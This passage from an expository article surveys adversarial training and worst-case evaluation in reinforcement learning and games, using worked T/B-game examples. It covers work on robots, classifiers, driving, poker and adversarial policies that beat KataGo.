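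*TCRL* (2026) applies gradually changing disturbances to constrained reinforcement learning, where the agent must also respect safety constraints. The limit on how much the disturbance can change may vary from step to step. Each choice of limits defines a different set of permitted attacks, so an agent's results against one set don't guarantee the same results against a larger one.

### Giving the adversary a different goal

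*Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, states that minimax and Nash equilibria are equivalent but argues against training on the zero-sum game. It argues that the attacker may stop improving, and the agent then overfits to a weak opponent. To avoid this, the paper changes the attacker's objective, rewarding it for safety failures as well as for lowering the robot's return.

Rewarding the attacker for making the robot fall may produce a better attacker, since a fall is a clearer signal than a slightly lower return. But the game is then no longer zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy may not be robust-optimal for the robot's original reward. An engineer can still train against this attacker, as long as the final test measures the original reward.

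*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related argument about image classifiers. The designer wants few misclassifications, but an error count changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient. Researchers instead train both the classifier and the adversary on a smooth substitute, and the paper argues that the resulting zero-sum game is fundamentally flawed.

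For example, suppose the usual substitute penalises a classifier by −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. One attack leaves probabilities of 0.40 for the correct label and 0.30 for each of two others, with a penalty of 0.92. A second leaves 0.45 for the correct label and 0.50 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.80. An attacker that maximises the penalty picks the first attack, which the classifier still answers correctly, even though the second would have caused an error. The paper's alternative gives the attacker and the classifier different objectives, and its algorithm, BETA, achieved competitive robustness on a standard set of small images.

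Penalties that make training more stable can also change the game. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that generates hostile trajectories. It proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium for an idealised version of the game that limits how far the adversary's choices may depart from a reference distribution. It measures this departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

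Suppose such a term penalises the column player in the T/B game by the KL divergence between their mixture and a fair coin toss. In the new equilibrium, the row player picks T with probability 0.88, and the value is 0.42. Against a column player who ignores the penalty, that strategy guarantees only 0.24, compared with 0.4 for the original equilibrium strategy. An agent that converges perfectly in a penalised game can therefore have a worse guarantee than the game's value suggests.

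### Exact tests of neural networks

In some games, researchers can avoid using learned attackers. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains agents using a learned model of the game but evaluates them on the true game. The evaluation computes the trained network's action probabilities at every information set and removes illegal moves, which gives a complete behavioural strategy for each player. Dynamic programming over the whole game tree then finds each player's best response. The resulting gap is exact for those strategies, regardless of how well training went. A gap computed on the learned model would depend on that model's accuracy.

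Rudolph and colleagues used exact tests to compare seven deep reinforcement learning methods. They trained agents 7,000 times with 350 settings, which took more than 345,000 hours of processor time. Four methods extended fictitious play, double oracle, counterfactual regret minimisation or a related approach to neural networks. The other three were generic policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy's probabilities to raise expected return. The more specialised methods didn't outperform the generic ones.

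This was surprising because ordinary self-play tends to cycle through strategies, as in the T/B game. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the generic methods work when they also keep each update small and reward the policy for remaining random. Earlier studies may have used too little of this reward, or chosen their settings based on matches between agents, which may not give a consistent ranking because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

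The T/B game shows why such a reward helps. Suppose we subtract from each player's payoff 0.05 times the squared distance between that player's probability and 1/2. With small enough steps, this penalty turns the circle into an inward spiral. The players settle near p = 0.802 and q = 0.406, and the row player's strategy guarantees 0.396. The penalty makes training converge and lowers the guarantee by only 0.004.

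The comparison also raises a question about GRAD, which adapts one of the four specialised methods, policy space response oracles. Liang and colleagues cite work in which algorithms of this type beat policy gradient methods in certain games. Rudolph and colleagues tested board and dice games, so their result doesn't show that GRAD's approach is unnecessary for robots. A fair test would give a well-tuned policy gradient method the same number of training steps and the same adversary as GRAD.

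### Noise from an opponent who must randomise

Even a well-designed method can learn slowly because equilibrium strategies are random. Fan and Farina (2026) trace part of the problem to how proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, evaluates actions, in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. PPO uses what happened next in sampled games to estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average.

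Suppose both players in the T/B game use their equilibrium mixtures, and the row player picks B. B's average payoff is 0.4, the same as T's, so the row player has no reason to change. But a single play of B yields either −2 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1.96, so estimating B's average payoff with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 38,400 plays. The noise remains even if the critic's value for every position is exact.

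Fan and Farina's method trains a critic to estimate the value of each action separately, then averages over the actions that players might have taken next. With an exact critic, this gives B's value of 0.4 from a single play, but an imperfect critic replaces the sampling noise with its own errors. In medium-sized games, the method reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of other methods. This modest improvement in the worst case suggests that noisy training explained part of the earlier shortfall.

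In larger games, Fan and Farina could report only match results. Their agent beat PerfectDou, a strong program for the card game Dou Dizhu, and had a positive win rate against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. These results don't rule out large losses to an opponent that exploits the agent's particular mistakes.

*BluffJAX* (2026) tested Deep CFR, which uses neural networks to approximate the regrets in counterfactual regret minimisation. The method came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations but struggled in Leduc hold'em, which is larger but still tiny compared with Texas hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues warn against judging methods only on games like Leduc, where success depends on getting a few recurring decisions exactly right. Large games require sensible play in a vast number of situations that the agent has never seen.

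### Strong programs with large worst-case losses

The Go program KataGo wins almost every ordinary match but still has a poor worst-case guarantee. It learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained adversaries to beat it. Their best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into serious mistakes and was not a strong Go player in general.

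The learned adversary's results show that KataGo's worst-case win rate at those settings was below 3%. A perfect player who takes each colour equally often wins at least half of its games, apart from draws, so KataGo's strategy was far from robust-optimal. In self-play, KataGo had mostly faced opponents that played like itself, and the adversary found positions that such opponents rarely create.

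A follow-up study in 2024 tried three defences: training on hand-built examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Newly trained adversaries beat all the defended programs, including some that had resisted the known attacks.
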